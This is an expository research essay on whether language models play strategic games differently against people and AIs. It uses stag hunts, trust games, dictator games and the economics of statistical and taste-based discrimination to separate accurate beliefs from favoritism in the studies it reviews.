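The collapse in the all-pay auction and the Nash demand game looks like a failure to learn from observed play. But much of it comes from how the experiment scores the answers. The past moves are noisy, and the probability that an opponent at level 1 or above makes a move s is proportional to

exp(10 × v(s))

where v(s) is the payoff of that move against the level below, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Moves that pay almost as much as the best one therefore appear often.

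In the all-pay auction, both players bid from 0 to 10 and pay their bids whether or not they win. The higher bidder wins a prize worth 12, and a tie gives each player 6. By this formula, a level 1 opponent bids 1 about 67 percent of the time, 2 about 22 percent and 3 about 7 percent. The scoring counts only a bid of 2 as correct, which is the best response to a bid of 1. But against the opponent's mix of bids, a bid of 3 earns more on average (8.1) than a bid of 2 (7.4).

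At every level from 1 to 8, the most profitable bid is also one higher than the "correct" one. A player who always maximized expected payoff would therefore score about 10 percent and be within one level about 90 percent of the time. The four models scored 10 to 18 percent and were within one level in 78 to 90 percent of trials. Their play looks much more like a good response to the evidence than a failure to use it.

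In the Nash demand game, players claim shares of a prize of 20, and the smaller claim receives 80 percent of its value if the claims add up to more than 20. The scoring accepts only a claim of 18 against a level 1 opponent, but that claim earns about 5.9 on average against the opponent's noisy moves, while a claim of 15 earns about 10.5.

In one case that the paper presents as a mismatch between belief and action, the models may have chosen the best response. In the number game, they almost always identified the level 9 opponent's usual choice of 52, but in 64 of 80 trials they chose 70 instead of the expected 50. Because the opponent chooses 52 only about 76 percent of the time, choosing 50 earns about 68 points on average, while choosing 70 guarantees 70 points.

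In the number game, where most opponents' moves clustered tightly around one number, the models scored 81 to 91 percent. The results suggest that these models can respond well to an opponent's past moves without being told its level. They also show that a player can know an opponent's most likely move and still have good reason not to choose the best reply to it.

### Learning while the game goes on

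Learning during a game requires a model to keep revising its forecast. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* tests this in an experiment with two possible opponents, one who chooses A 28 percent of the time and one who chooses it 63 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, each A should multiply the odds that the model faces the second opponent by 0.63/0.28 = 2.25. Llama's internal belief changed by about the right amount in early rounds, but later it reacted too little to new moves. For the three open models, the correlation between actual and correct changes in belief fell below half of its starting value by round 10. The stated beliefs of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 deteriorated more slowly.

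Better models can nevertheless learn to beat a predictable opponent. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT 5.1 and GPT OSS 120B play rock-paper-scissors against 15 programs. Each model played 20 games of 300 rounds against every program. The researchers compared the models with 411 people who had played the same programs in an earlier study. Some programs followed a simple rule 90 percent of the time, such as playing whatever would have beaten the opponent's last move. Others looked for patterns in the opponent's moves and tried to counter the next move.

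Choosing at random is the equilibrium strategy in rock-paper-scissors and wins a third of the rounds. A player who works out the rule a simple opponent follows can win about 90 percent. Wang and colleagues report that the strongest models won more often than people did and could beat more complex opponents.

To explain the difference, they searched automatically for short computer programs that predicted each player's choices. The best simple programs for people and for Gemini 2.5 Pro both included a model of the opponent, and Gemini's was more detailed. The researchers caution that a program can predict a player's choices well without working the way the player does, so the programs are weaker evidence of Gemini's beliefs than its win rate is of its ability to adapt.

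A model could therefore predict an opponent's moves from the ones it has already seen instead of from a label, at least in a long game against an opponent that follows a stable rule. After hundreds of moves, it has little need to know whether a person or an AI made them. But a guessing game played once gives it no earlier moves to learn from, so the label may be all it has. If the opponent reacts to the model's moves, as tit-for-tat does, the moves the model sees also depend partly on its own play.

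### What a change in play can show

A model can play differently toward AIs and people while expecting the same from both. The counterpart's label might prompt a stock answer or change how much weight the model gives the counterpart's payoff. Different beliefs can also lead to the same play. In a prisoner's dilemma, a model should defect whether it expects its opponent to choose at random or always to cooperate. In Kim's experiment, gpt-4.1-nano's median guess was 0 under every label, but that does not show that it expected people and AIs to guess alike.

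A model can also play well without an accurate belief about who its opponent is. In one version of the experiment with two possible opponents, Llama chose the best response 94 percent of the time, even though its belief about which opponent it faced was harder to decode than in the simplest version. It may have responded directly to the payoffs and past moves without working out who had made those moves.

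A better test of the belief explanation would ask the model to forecast the average guess under each label, then compare its guesses with the best responses to those forecasts. The forecast and the guess should come from separate conversations, because having a forecast in the prompt can change how a model plays. Suppose a model expects 17 people to average 30 and 17 AIs to average 6. The best responses are 19.6 and 3.9. If it guesses 20 and 0, its beliefs account for about 16 points of the 20-point gap between its guesses, and something else must explain the rest. Elicited beliefs can also help detect favoritism.

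## When a partner's rationality and predictability should change play

Correct forecasts of people and AIs do not always call for different play, because in some games the best response does not depend on the counterpart. The table shows what a player who cares only about its own payoff has to forecast in several games, and what a new forecast can justify:

| Game | What the player has to forecast | What a new forecast can justify |
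|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, one round | Nothing | No change |
| Guessing game, two players | Nothing | No change |
| Guessing game, three or more players | The average guess | A somewhat higher or lower guess |
| Demand game | The counterpart's claim | A smaller claim against a tougher counterpart |
| Stag hunt | The chance that the partner cooperates | A switch of action at a threshold |
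| Matching pennies | Which side the opponent favors | A switch to the side that beats it |
| Prisoner's dilemma, many rounds | Whether the partner returns cooperation | Cooperating instead of defecting |
| Trust game, one round | The share that the partner returns | Sending everything instead of nothing |

### Games with a dominant action

In Affonso's prisoner's dilemma, players get 3 points each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 and 0 if only one defects. In a single round, defecting therefore earns 2 points more against a cooperator and 1 point more against a defector. A player who wants only points for itself should defect against people and AIs alike, however rational it thinks they are. If a model cooperates with one and defects against the other, it has either made a mistake or given weight to something else, such as its counterpart's payoff. (This assumes that a player's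 choice has no bearing on its counterpart's, which is open to dispute when the counterpart is an exact copy.)

In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, there is also a dominant action, which is to bid exactly what the item is worth to the bidder. Affonso reports that the models bid close to that value.

In the two-player guessing game, 0 is the dominant choice, so beliefs about the opponent should not affect a player's guess. Yet all five models that Alekseenko and colleagues tested guessed lower against conference audiences than against first-year students. The average guess fell from 23.6 to 19.5 for GPT-4o mini, from 22.6 to 5.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 18.7 to 0.9 for Llama 4 Maverick. None of the 500 written explanations identified 0 as the dominant choice. These models seem to associate sophisticated opponents with low numbers whether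 or not the rules justify it. They may do the same in larger groups, where guessing lower against sophisticated opponents is the right response.

### Games where the reply shifts by degrees

With three or more players, the best guess depends on the average guess expected from the other players. When p = 2/3, each 10-point drop in that expected average lowers the best guess by about 6.5 points in a group of 18 and 5.7 points in a group of three. A 20-point gap between a model's guesses against people and against AIs is therefore a best response only if the model expects their averages to differ by about 31 points in the larger group or 35 in the smaller one.

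In other games, a player should choose a lower number when it expects its partner to choose a higher one. Suppose two players each claim part of 100 points and get nothing if their claims add up to more than 100. The best response is 45 against someone who is sure to claim 55, and 55 against someone who is sure to claim 45. If a model expects AIs to claim more than people do, it should therefore claim less when playing with AIs. This looks like generosity toward AIs to an observer who sees only the claims.

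Such a forecast would need to be about particular models. According to Affonso, Anthropic's models claim 32 to 41 percent of the total in this type of game, and OpenAI's newest models claim more.

### The stag hunt

In a stag hunt, a small change in belief can reverse the best response. Two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, and either can catch a hare alone. A player's payoffs might be as follows:

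| | Partner chooses stag | Partner chooses hare |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses stag | 4 | 0 |
| Player chooses hare | 3 | 2 |

Let q be the probability that the partner chooses stag. Choosing stag then earns 4q on average, and choosing hare earns 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q. Stag is at least as good as hare when

4q ≥ 2 + q, which means q ≥ 2/3

Suppose a model correctly believes that AIs choose stag 80 percent of the time and people 60 percent of the time. With an AI, stag earns 3.2 on average and hare 2.8, so the model should choose stag. With a person, stag earns 2.4 on average and hare 2.6, so it should choose hare. Both choices maximize the model's own expected payoff, even if it gives no weight to either partner's.

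The threshold depends on the payoffs. If hunting hare while the partner hunts stag paid 2 instead of 3, hare would always earn 2 and the threshold would be one half. The model should then choose stag with both kinds of partner. A difference in beliefs should change the model's choice only when the threshold lies between the two forecasts, so the same model could treat people and AIs alike in one stag hunt and differently in another.

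The 60 percent figure is hypothetical. In Dvorak and colleagues' experiment, 70 percent of people cooperated in a stag hunt when ChatGPT made the other player's decision. Their game used different payoffs, but with the payoffs above, 70 percent would be just enough to justify choosing stag.

### What the switch costs the partner

The model gains very little by choosing hare with a person, and the person loses a lot. If the model chooses stag, the person gets 4 by choosing stag (60 percent of the time) and 3 by choosing hare (40 percent), or 3.6 on average. If the model chooses hare, the person gets nothing by choosing stag and 2 by choosing hare, or 0.8 on average:

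| The model's choice | Model's expected payoff | Person's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Hare | 2.6 | 0.8 |

By switching from stag to hare, the model gains 0.2 and the person loses 2.8. For any q, the switch changes the model's expected payoff by 2 − 3q and lowers its partner's by 1 + 3q. Near the threshold, the switch barely changes the model's expected payoff but lowers its partner's by about 3 points.

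A player therefore loses little by holding a mistaken belief. Suppose the true figure for people is 70 percent, but the model believes it is 60 percent and chooses hare. The model loses 0.1 points per game because of this mistake, and the person loses 3.1. If a developer trained the model only on its own payoffs, the error would hardly affect its results.

The belief can also be self-fulfilling. People who learn that the model usually chooses hare with them should choose hare too, which lowers the 60 percent further. AIs that can count on the model to choose stag should keep choosing it. A modest initial difference between the two groups could therefore grow until AIs always cooperate with each other and the model and people never do, even though everyone best-responds throughout.

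### Rational players can be hard to predict

In the stag hunt, both players choosing stag is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both choosing hare. Even common knowledge of rationality doesn't determine which one they will play, so it doesn't imply that they choose stag 80 percent of the time. A player with no idea what its partner will do might treat both choices as equally likely, in which case hare earns 2.5 on average and stag earns 2. A model that chooses stag with AIs because "AIs are rational" also needs a reason to expect the better equilibrium, such as a record of past play or a shared habit of choosing the option with the highest joint payoff.

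The available measurements don't show how often a model chooses stag. Affonso gives coordination rates of 0.62 to 0.85 for the 25 models, but these combine results from six games.

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. A rational player is deliberately unpredictable, because a player who shows heads 60 percent of the time will lose 60 percent of rounds to an opponent who notices. The only equilibrium is for both to choose each side half the time, and Affonso finds that models come close to it. Against an opponent who plays this way, heads and tails do equally well, so knowing that the opponent is rational gives no reason to choose either. Knowing that a less rational opponent favors heads is more useful, because a player can then choose the side that wins against heads.

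A player can also be predictable without being rational. In Barak and Costa-Gomes's experiment, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 both guessed 50 in the two-thirds game, a poor guess that other players could easily plan for.

### The granny and the game theorist

People seem to find an expert easier to predict than a novice. In *Granny versus game theorist* (Eichberger, Kelsey and Schipper, 2008), 18 students in Bonn played 12 games against an 84-year-old grandmother from a village in Saxony and a professor of economic theory, both real people who had made their choices in advance. The students read in the instructions that the grandmother had had some difficulty understanding the experiment.

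Thirteen of the 18 students (72 percent) said they could guess the game theorist's behavior better than the grandmother's, and the same share preferred to play against him. On a scale from 0 to 5, they rated their certainty about his behavior at 3.3 and about hers at 1.6. These answers measure the students' confidence, not the accuracy of their guesses.

Four of the games resembled a stag hunt. A safe action paid a fixed amount, while a riskier one paid 100 if the other player chose the matching action and nothing otherwise. The safe action paid 25 in the first of these games and 70, 86 and 97 in the others, so to choose the risky action, a player had to be about 25 percent confident of a match in the first game and 97 percent confident in the last. Overall, students chose the safe action 55 percent of the time against the grandmother and 33 percent against the game theorist. They chose the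 risky action 47 percent of the time against the grandmother and 58 percent against the game theorist. With only 18 students, neither difference was significant by the usual standard (p = 0.08 for the safe action). The two figures for the grandmother add up to 102 percent, so at least one must be slightly off.

Eichberger and colleagues attribute the caution to ambiguity aversion, a reluctance to rely on uncertain probabilities. In their model, a player gives each possibility only as much weight as it is confident in, and assigns the remaining weight to the worst outcome. In the stag hunt above, let v be the weight the player confidently puts on its partner choosing stag. Choosing stag is then worth 4v and choosing hare 2 + v, so the threshold is still 2/3, but it now applies to v instead of q.

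Suppose a player's best estimate is that people and AIs each choose stag 70 percent of the time. It is sure of the estimate for AIs, but for people it is confident only that the rate is at least 60 percent. Under this model, it chooses stag with AIs and hare with people, whereas a player that maximizes expected payoff would choose stag with both. Predictability can therefore explain a difference in play even when the player expects the same average behavior from both. Whether it justifies the difference depends on whether ambiguity aversion counts as rational.

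Feeling able to predict the game theorist did not consistently bring the students closer to equilibrium play. The other eight games each had a single equilibrium. In four of them, students chose the equilibrium action 78 percent of the time against him and 68 percent against the grandmother. In the remaining four, they chose it 35 percent of the time against him and 39 percent against her. Neither difference was significant. In those last four games, their most common choice against him (44 percent) was an action that neither the equilibrium nor caution could explain. Eichberger and colleagues suspect that the order of the games confused them.

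Facing both opponents also changed how students treated the grandmother. Another 18 students, who faced only her, felt more certain about her behavior (2.6, versus 1.6 among those who faced both), but they more often considered several of her actions possible and played more cautiously against her. A third group, who faced fellow students, rated their certainty at 2.7 and played almost identically to the group that faced only the grandmother. A prompt that mentions both people and AIs could likewise change how a model plays toward each.

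### Repeated games

When the same players meet many times, the most important question is whether the partner will return cooperation. Take Affonso's payoffs and suppose that after every round there is a 70 percent chance of another. The partner either plays tit-for-tat or always defects, and the player has the same two options. Its expected totals are:

| | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always defects |
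|---|---|---|
| Player plays tit-for-tat | 10 | 2.3 |
| Player always defects | 7.3 | 3.3 |

These totals have the structure of a stag hunt. Tit-for-tat is the better choice if there is at least a 27 percent chance that the partner plays it too. With a 90 percent chance of another round, the threshold falls to about 6 percent, because the player risks one bad round for many good ones. A player who expects AIs to reciprocate somewhat less often than people do would then rarely have reason to treat them differently.

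The partner's depth of reasoning matters much less. When the game has no fixed end, mutual tit-for-tat and mutual defection are both equilibria, so a perfectly rational partner might do either. When the last round is fixed and each player is sure the other will follow the same reasoning, rational players should in theory defect in that round, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. Affonso cites an analysis by the economist David Kreps and colleagues in which a player instead builds a reputation for cooperating and exploits it near the end. Gemini 3 Pro's switch to defection in the tenth and last round fits that pattern. Such a partner is highly strategic, but cooperating with it for most of the game is still worthwhile.

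Affonso also measured reciprocity directly, as the share of rounds in which a model cooperated after its opponent had cooperated or defected. From these rates one can estimate what a player would earn per round by always cooperating or always defecting:

| Model | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Points from always cooperating | Points from always defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
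| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | 0.4 | 1.9 |

The estimates are rough because the rates combine several games and opponents and leave out the first round. But the differences are large enough that a player should cooperate with the first two models and defect against the others. Llama 3.3 70B even cooperates more often with opponents who have just defected. A player who knows only that its partner is an AI cannot tell which of these models it is facing. A reputation for rationality would not help, since Claude Opus 4.6 is far more capable than Llama 3.3 70B and also a far better partner.

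People adjust their cooperation to a partner's ability. Alekseenko and colleagues cite an experiment in which high-ability players cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma after learning that their partner had low ability. In a repeated game, this could be a best response if less able partners are worse at keeping cooperation going, but in a single round, a partner's ability should make no difference.

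### Trusting a person or an AI

In the trust game, how much to send depends on how much the sender expects to get back. The money triples on the way, so each dollar sent brings back 3r dollars if the receiver returns a share r of what arrives. A sender that wants only to maximize its expected earnings should therefore send the full $10 if it expects r to be above one third, and nothing if it expects r to be lower.

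People's average return is close to this threshold. A meta-analysis cited in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (Yan, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) found an average return of 37.2 percent, so a sender gets back about $11.16 for every $10 sent. A sender who correctly expected people to return 37 percent and AIs 30 percent would be right to send people everything and AIs nothing.

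Believing that AIs are more rational could lower trust in them. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans et al., 2025) sets out the standard argument for a single round, that a self-interested receiver keeps everything and a sender who foresees this sends nothing. This argument assumes the receiver is selfish, but a receiver who values fairness can return half and still be rational. In the paper's tests, run in late 2023 and early 2024, ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard all sent well above zero, even when the prompt told them to be selfish. ChatGPT-4 and Claude exchanged more when the game lasted six rounds, as the prospect of future exchanges would justify, but Bard did not.

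In an early comparison of the two labels, *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024), Xie, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 and several older or smaller models play the trust game, each as 53 invented characters. Most of the models trusted people more, sending more money when the prompt described the receiver as a human than when it described an AI agent. Vicuna-33b, an open model from 2023, sent humans $0.40 more than its usual amount and AI agents $0.84 less, a gap of $1.24.

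The gap could reflect a belief that AIs return less. Xie and colleagues also ran a version of the game in which the receiver could not return anything. People in an earlier study sent $6.00 on average in the normal game and $3.60 in this version, so expected returns may account for about $2.40. GPT-4 sent $6.90 and $6.30, so at most $0.60 of what it sent depended on getting something back. The comparison of humans and AI agents used only the normal game, so the reason for the gap remains unknown.

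In another of their tests, the models chose between a fixed sum and a 46 percent chance of winning more, where the outcome depended either on a gamble or on whether another player proved trustworthy. GPT-4 took the chance 72 percent of the time with a player and 21 percent with the gamble. People showed a smaller difference in the same direction (54 and 29 percent). GPT-4 was evidently more willing to take a risk on a person, and a forecast of the odds cannot explain this because they were the same in both cases.

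Yan and colleagues measured models' expectations by asking for them directly, rather than inferring them from the amounts the models send. They showed a model five past exchanges and asked what share the next receiver would return. They then generated five new exchanges from its answer, asked again, and repeated this for 30 rounds. Five exchanges provide only a little evidence, so the answers drift toward what the model expected before it saw any. Of the 20 models, GPT-4.1 came closest to the human pattern, while GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast expected lower returns than people give. The prompt did not say whether the players were people or AIs.

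In a second experiment, Yan and colleagues varied the description of the sender and asked GPT-4.1 what share the receiver would return. GPT-4.1 estimated 18 percent for a sender described as neither kind nor competent. Competence alone raised the estimate to 20 percent, kindness alone to 35 percent, and both together to 45 percent. The model apparently expects people to repay kindness and to care little about competence. If it applies the same stereotype to AIs, describing an AI as highly capable would barely increase the trust it receives. A sender also has to consider how the receiver sees it. By these figures, a sender who seems competent but unkind should keep its money, because sending $10 would bring back only about $6.

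The newest test, by Kumar and colleagues, varies the partner's label while keeping its record the same. After ten fair exchanges, their copy of Qwen3-32B trained on exploitative portrayals of AI users sent $7.30 to a person and $3.70 to an AI-assistant user. It forecast about $15 back from the AI-assistant user, which would have justified sending the full $10. Two differently trained versions of a second model, OLMo, also sent little to an unfamiliar person. One forecast $12.60 back and sent $3.40, while the other forecast $13.20 and sent $1.10. Caution about risk could explain some of the shortfall, but the forecasts do not explain the difference between the two versions, since the one with the slightly higher forecast sent less.

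Kumar and colleagues also replaced the receiver's decision with a random device that had the same record. After ten exchanges with poor returns, the Qwen copy trained on exploitative portrayals sent $0.08 to a person and $7.19 to the device. If it expected the same return from both, it should have sent the same amount. It may have expected less from the person because it treated the person's record as a sign of character and the device's as bad luck. Or it may have sent less to avoid rewarding a person who had exploited others.

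## How to tell a best response from favoritism

In a stag hunt, a model that chooses stag with AIs and hare with people may have accurate beliefs about both, or it may be mistaken about people. It may also care more about what AIs earn, or react to the word "AI" without predicting what the other player will do. All four explanations fit the same choices. Better information would correct a mistaken belief but not favoritism, and an accurate belief may need no correction.

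### A weight on the partner's payoff

A best response, as used so far, assumes a player who cares only about its own payoff. To allow for favoritism, the rule needs a weight, w, on the partner's payoff. A model facing a partner of kind k (a person or an AI) then chooses the action a that maximizes

Σ b_k(a′) [u(a, a′) + w_k v(a, a′)]

Here b_k(a′) is the probability that the model gives to the partner's action a′, u is the model's own payoff, and v is the partner's. With w = 0 the model ignores the partner's payoff, and with w = 1 it weights both payoffs equally. A negative w means that it would give up some of its own payoff to make the partner worse off. Favoritism toward AIs means that w is higher for AIs than for people, regardless of the model's beliefs about either.

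In the stag hunt, if a model expects 60 percent of people to choose stag, choosing hare raises its own expected payoff by 0.2 points and lowers the person's by 2.8. It therefore chooses hare if w, the weight it gives the other player's payoff, is below about 0.07 (0.2/2.8). If it expects 80 percent of AIs to choose stag, it chooses stag with them for any w above about −0.12. So a model that gives people and AIs the same weight, anywhere between −0.12 and 0.07, chooses hare with people and stag with AIs. These choices show that the model gives people's payoffs little weight, but not that it gives AIs' payoffs more.

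Each row of this table describes a model that would make those choices:

| Explanation | Expects stag from people | People actually choose stag | Expects stag from AIs (correctly) | w for people | w for AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate belief | 60% | 60% | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| Mistaken belief | 60% | 70% | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| Favoritism | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.2 |
| Response to the label | No forecast | Any rate | No forecast | None | None |

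The explanations can also combine, and the line between a mistaken belief and a bare response to the label is not always clear. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) changed only a job's title, to an AI-related one. Models then predicted a salary about 10 percent higher. One could call this a mistaken belief about salaries or a reflex triggered by the word "AI", and a similar reflex could raise or lower the number a model chooses in a game.

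### Taste-based and statistical discrimination

Economists face the same problem when they study how employers or lenders treat different social groups. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) traces the standard explanations to a few earlier works. In Gary Becker's 1957 account, employers treat members of a group worse because they dislike dealing with them. Economists call this taste-based discrimination, and it corresponds to a difference in w.

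In statistical discrimination, the employer doesn't dislike the applicant's group but cannot observe how productive the applicant is, and so relies on a correct belief about the group's average. Edmund Phelps (1972) took the difference between groups as given, while in Kenneth Arrow's version (1973) employers' expectations help to create it. Dennis Aigner and Glen Cain (1977) considered groups whose productivity varies by different amounts. Their version is the closest to the case of a language model that treats people and AIs differently because one kind is easier to predict.

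Bohren and colleagues add inaccurate statistical discrimination, in which the employer doesn't dislike the group but is wrong about it. Such errors can come from a habit of exaggerating whatever distinguishes a group. Florida has a higher share of old people than the rest of the United States, so someone may wrongly conclude that most Floridians are old. Similarly, AIs choose 0 in the guessing game more often than people do, so a model may mistakenly come to expect 0 from nearly every AI.

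Researchers have mostly ignored the possibility that discrimination results from mistaken beliefs. Bohren and colleagues reviewed papers on discrimination published in ten journals between 1990 and 2018. About 62 percent distinguished taste-based from statistical discrimination, but fewer than 7 percent allowed for mistaken beliefs.

Researchers who ignore mistaken beliefs will see favoritism where there is none. Suppose that people and AIs both return 37 percent in the trust game, and that a model sends people $10 and AIs nothing. A researcher who assumes that the model knows the return rates will conclude that it dislikes AIs. But a self-interested model that wrongly expected AIs to return 30 percent would send the same amounts.

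Assuming that the model's beliefs are accurate can also hide a dislike of AIs. If AIs return 30 percent, sending them nothing looks like a sensible response. But if the model wrongly expects them to return 37 percent, it believes that sending money would be profitable, so something other than expected profit must explain why it sends nothing.

Bohren and colleagues call the set of all beliefs and preferences that produce the same discrimination an isodiscrimination curve. In the stag hunt, a model is indifferent between stag and hare if it expects stag 50 percent of the time and has a w of 0.2, expects it 60 percent of the time and has a w of 0.07, or expects it two thirds of the time and has a w of 0. A researcher can't distinguish these combinations by observing the same choice more times, and needs a different game or a measure of beliefs.

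### Comparing a trust game with a dictator game

In *Discrimination in a Segmented Society*, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) had participants in Israeli Jewish society play several games with partners of different ethnic origins. In the trust game, participants systematically mistrusted men of Eastern origin, whose families came from Asia or Africa. They might have expected these men to return less money, or cared less about what the men earned.

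In a dictator game, one player divides a sum and the other has no say, so beliefs about the partner's play drop out of the choice rule and only w remains. Fershtman and Gneezy used this game to conclude that the mistrust came from mistaken ethnic stereotypes and not from a taste for discrimination. The game is evidence against a taste for discrimination, but showing that a stereotype is mistaken also requires knowing how much each group returns.

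They also ran an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. In this game, a different stereotype reversed the direction of the discrimination. Beliefs could easily explain this reversal where dislike alone would not, because a player who expects a group to reject low offers has reason to offer it more.

Feldman, Kricheli-Katz and Porat (2026), in *Are All Types of Discrimination Created Equal?*, took a similar approach with a large random sample of Jewish Israelis. They used dictator and trust games, plus a competence game to measure beliefs about a partner's ability and intelligence. Studies of language models also need to separate beliefs about competence from beliefs about trustworthiness, since expecting people to reason less well than AIs is different from expecting them to return less money.

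A gap in how a player treats two groups can also mean that it treats one badly or that it treats the other unusually well. Fershtman, Gneezy and Verboven (2005), in *Discrimination and Nepotism*, distinguished these cases by adding anonymous partners with no clear group affiliation. Xie and colleagues included a similar baseline in their trust game with language models by recording what each model sent to a partner with no label. But a model may assume that an unlabeled partner is a person, in which case the baseline isn't neutral.

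### Dictator games with AI and human recipients

The closest equivalent for language models is a December 2022 experiment reported in *Evidence of behavior consistent with self-interest and altruism*. Johnson and Obradovich (2023) offered four OpenAI models 10 to 1,000 tokens, the units in which OpenAI sells access to its models. Each model could share its tokens with another model, the human experimenter or a charity. The most capable of the four, text-davinci-003, shared a median of 32 to 36 percent with other models, 22 percent with the experimenter and 24 percent with the charity.

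Since no recipient could respond, forecasts of their play cannot explain the gap. Johnson and Obradovich compare it to parochialism, a preference for one's own group. But the prompts also said that the other models would get tokens, while the experimenter and the charity would get the tokens' value in money. The experimenter was also paying for the tokens, so sharing with him meant returning some of his own money. The charity received almost as little as he did, which fits the difference between tokens and money at least as well as it fits a bias against people.

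The three weaker models shared about 1 percent or less with every recipient, but we can infer little about their generosity from this, because in a separate task that involved no one else, they chose the highest available payoff less than a fifth of the time, compared with 92 percent for text-davinci-003. No study appears to have repeated this design with newer models.

Even a well-matched dictator game could miss favoritism that affects play in other games. If every dollar given up brings the recipient one dollar, the choice rule predicts that a model gives nothing unless w is at least 1. A model with a w of 0.5 for AIs and 0 for people would keep everything with either recipient. In the stag hunt, however, the person loses 14 points for every point the model gains by choosing hare, so a w of about 0.07 is enough to change the choice. A dictator game would have to multiply gifts by 14 to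 detect that weight. Xie and colleagues' version multiplies them by three, so a model would start giving at a w of one third.

Many models split the money evenly, which this choice rule does not predict. *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models, including GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3 Haiku, with ten wordings of the instructions. Most tended toward an even split, while people in dictator games give away about 28 percent on average. Generosity in the dictator game can reflect concern for the recipient, but *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) also lists fairness norms and self-image among the usual interpretations. A model that gives everyone half by default could still favor AIs in a game that doesn't allow an even split.

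Other models react to details that should not matter. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave away far more when the prompt called the currency "BTC" than when it called it "Bitcoin". Longer system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a model, also made several models more generous. Einwiller and colleagues did not vary whether the recipient was a person or an AI. Anyone who does will need to test many wordings of each prompt, because a difference between just two prompts could come from their wording rather than from the recipient.

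### Dividing points between others

A model can also divide points between two recipients and keep none. Under the choice rule, it should give all the points to the recipient with the higher w, even if the difference is tiny. The task can therefore reveal slight favoritism, but it can't measure how strong the favoritism is.

Wang and colleagues used this kind of task in their study of AI agents and human outsiders. In one version, the even division gave each recipient 12 points. When both groups consisted of agents, the agents on average chose close to 15 points for their own group and 9 for the other. When the other group consisted of people, they chose close to 12 for each. Human outsiders thus received more than AI outsiders, which is evidence against a general preference for AIs over people, at least when the agents give up nothing themselves.

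In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) found that agents favored their own group less when giving points away left fewer for themselves. The study covered fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models and used arbitrary group names such as Blue and Gold, not human and AI labels. When agents divided ten points between a member of their own group and an outsider, the label alone created a gap of more than 3 points in twelve of the OpenAI models, with a median of about 6. When agents could keep points for themselves, the median fell to about 2. Chen concludes that models are encouraged to act out their group membership when they give up nothing by doing so.

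Part of this drop is arithmetic, since an agent that keeps some points has fewer left to divide unequally. In one version, GPT-4.1 mini kept about four points and gave its own group 2.6 more than the outsider. Its own group still received over 70 percent of what it gave away, down from about 80 percent when it could keep nothing, so the label's influence shrank less than the gap in points did.

The agents' treatment of outsiders also depended on what they had seen others do. When Chen showed them an invented history in which everyone split evenly, favoritism nearly disappeared. When the history showed their own group favoring the other side, every model did so too. In these models, w is not a fixed attitude toward a group, and a single dictator game may measure whatever norm the prompt suggests.

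### Games with a dominant action

In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, a self-interested player defects whatever it expects, so a model that cooperates only with AIs seems to reveal favoritism. But defection is dominant only for a player with a low w. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating with a cooperator costs 2 points and brings the partner 3 more. Cooperating with a defector costs 1 point and brings the partner 4 more. If q is the chance that the partner cooperates, a model should cooperate when

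w ≥ (1 + q)/(4 − q)

The threshold rises from 0.25 when the partner is sure to defect to 0.67 when it is sure to cooperate. A model with a w of 0.4 for everyone would therefore cooperate with a partner it expects to cooperate 30 percent of the time and defect against one it expects to cooperate 60 percent of the time. It treats the two differently because of its beliefs, even though it favors neither. The test is more informative when a model expects AIs to cooperate at least as often as people do but cooperates only with AIs, because the rule then implies a higher w for AIs.

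But people don't seem to follow this rule. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) compared participants' choices in a prisoner's dilemma with their predictions of their partner's choices. In nearly half of the cases, participants expected cooperation and cooperated, and in about a quarter they expected defection and defected. A model that also reciprocates expected cooperation might cooperate only with AIs because it expects more cooperation from them, without valuing their payoffs more in general.

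The two-player guessing game is a better test of whether a model is responding to the label alone, because a model with w below 1 has no reason to guess above 0, whatever it expects its counterpart to guess. A model that guessed 0 against an AI and 20 against a person would be making a mistake or repeating an association, as the models tested by Alekseenko and colleagues apparently did when told they were playing conference audiences or students. Comparing guesses against people and AIs would need a new experiment.

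### Asking for the forecast

A researcher can also ask for the model's forecasts and check how much of the difference in play they explain, as in the earlier guessing-game example. Bohren and colleagues recommend this method for people and tried it in a hiring experiment. Participants acting as employers saw 20 profiles that listed details such as age, gender, country and favorite drinks, but not how well the worker had done on a set of questions. The participants stated the highest wage they would pay each worker, and the researchers also collected their beliefs about the workers. Checking whether those beliefs are accurate also requires the workers' real scores.

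With language models, the leftover difference is harder to interpret. The open models in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* often failed to best-respond to their own stated forecasts, in games where they had no reason to favor anyone. A fairer test compares how far the model departs from its best response under each label. If it sends both people and AIs $4 too little, it has a general problem acting on its forecasts. Favoritism is a more plausible explanation if it sends people $4 too little but sends AIs the right amount.

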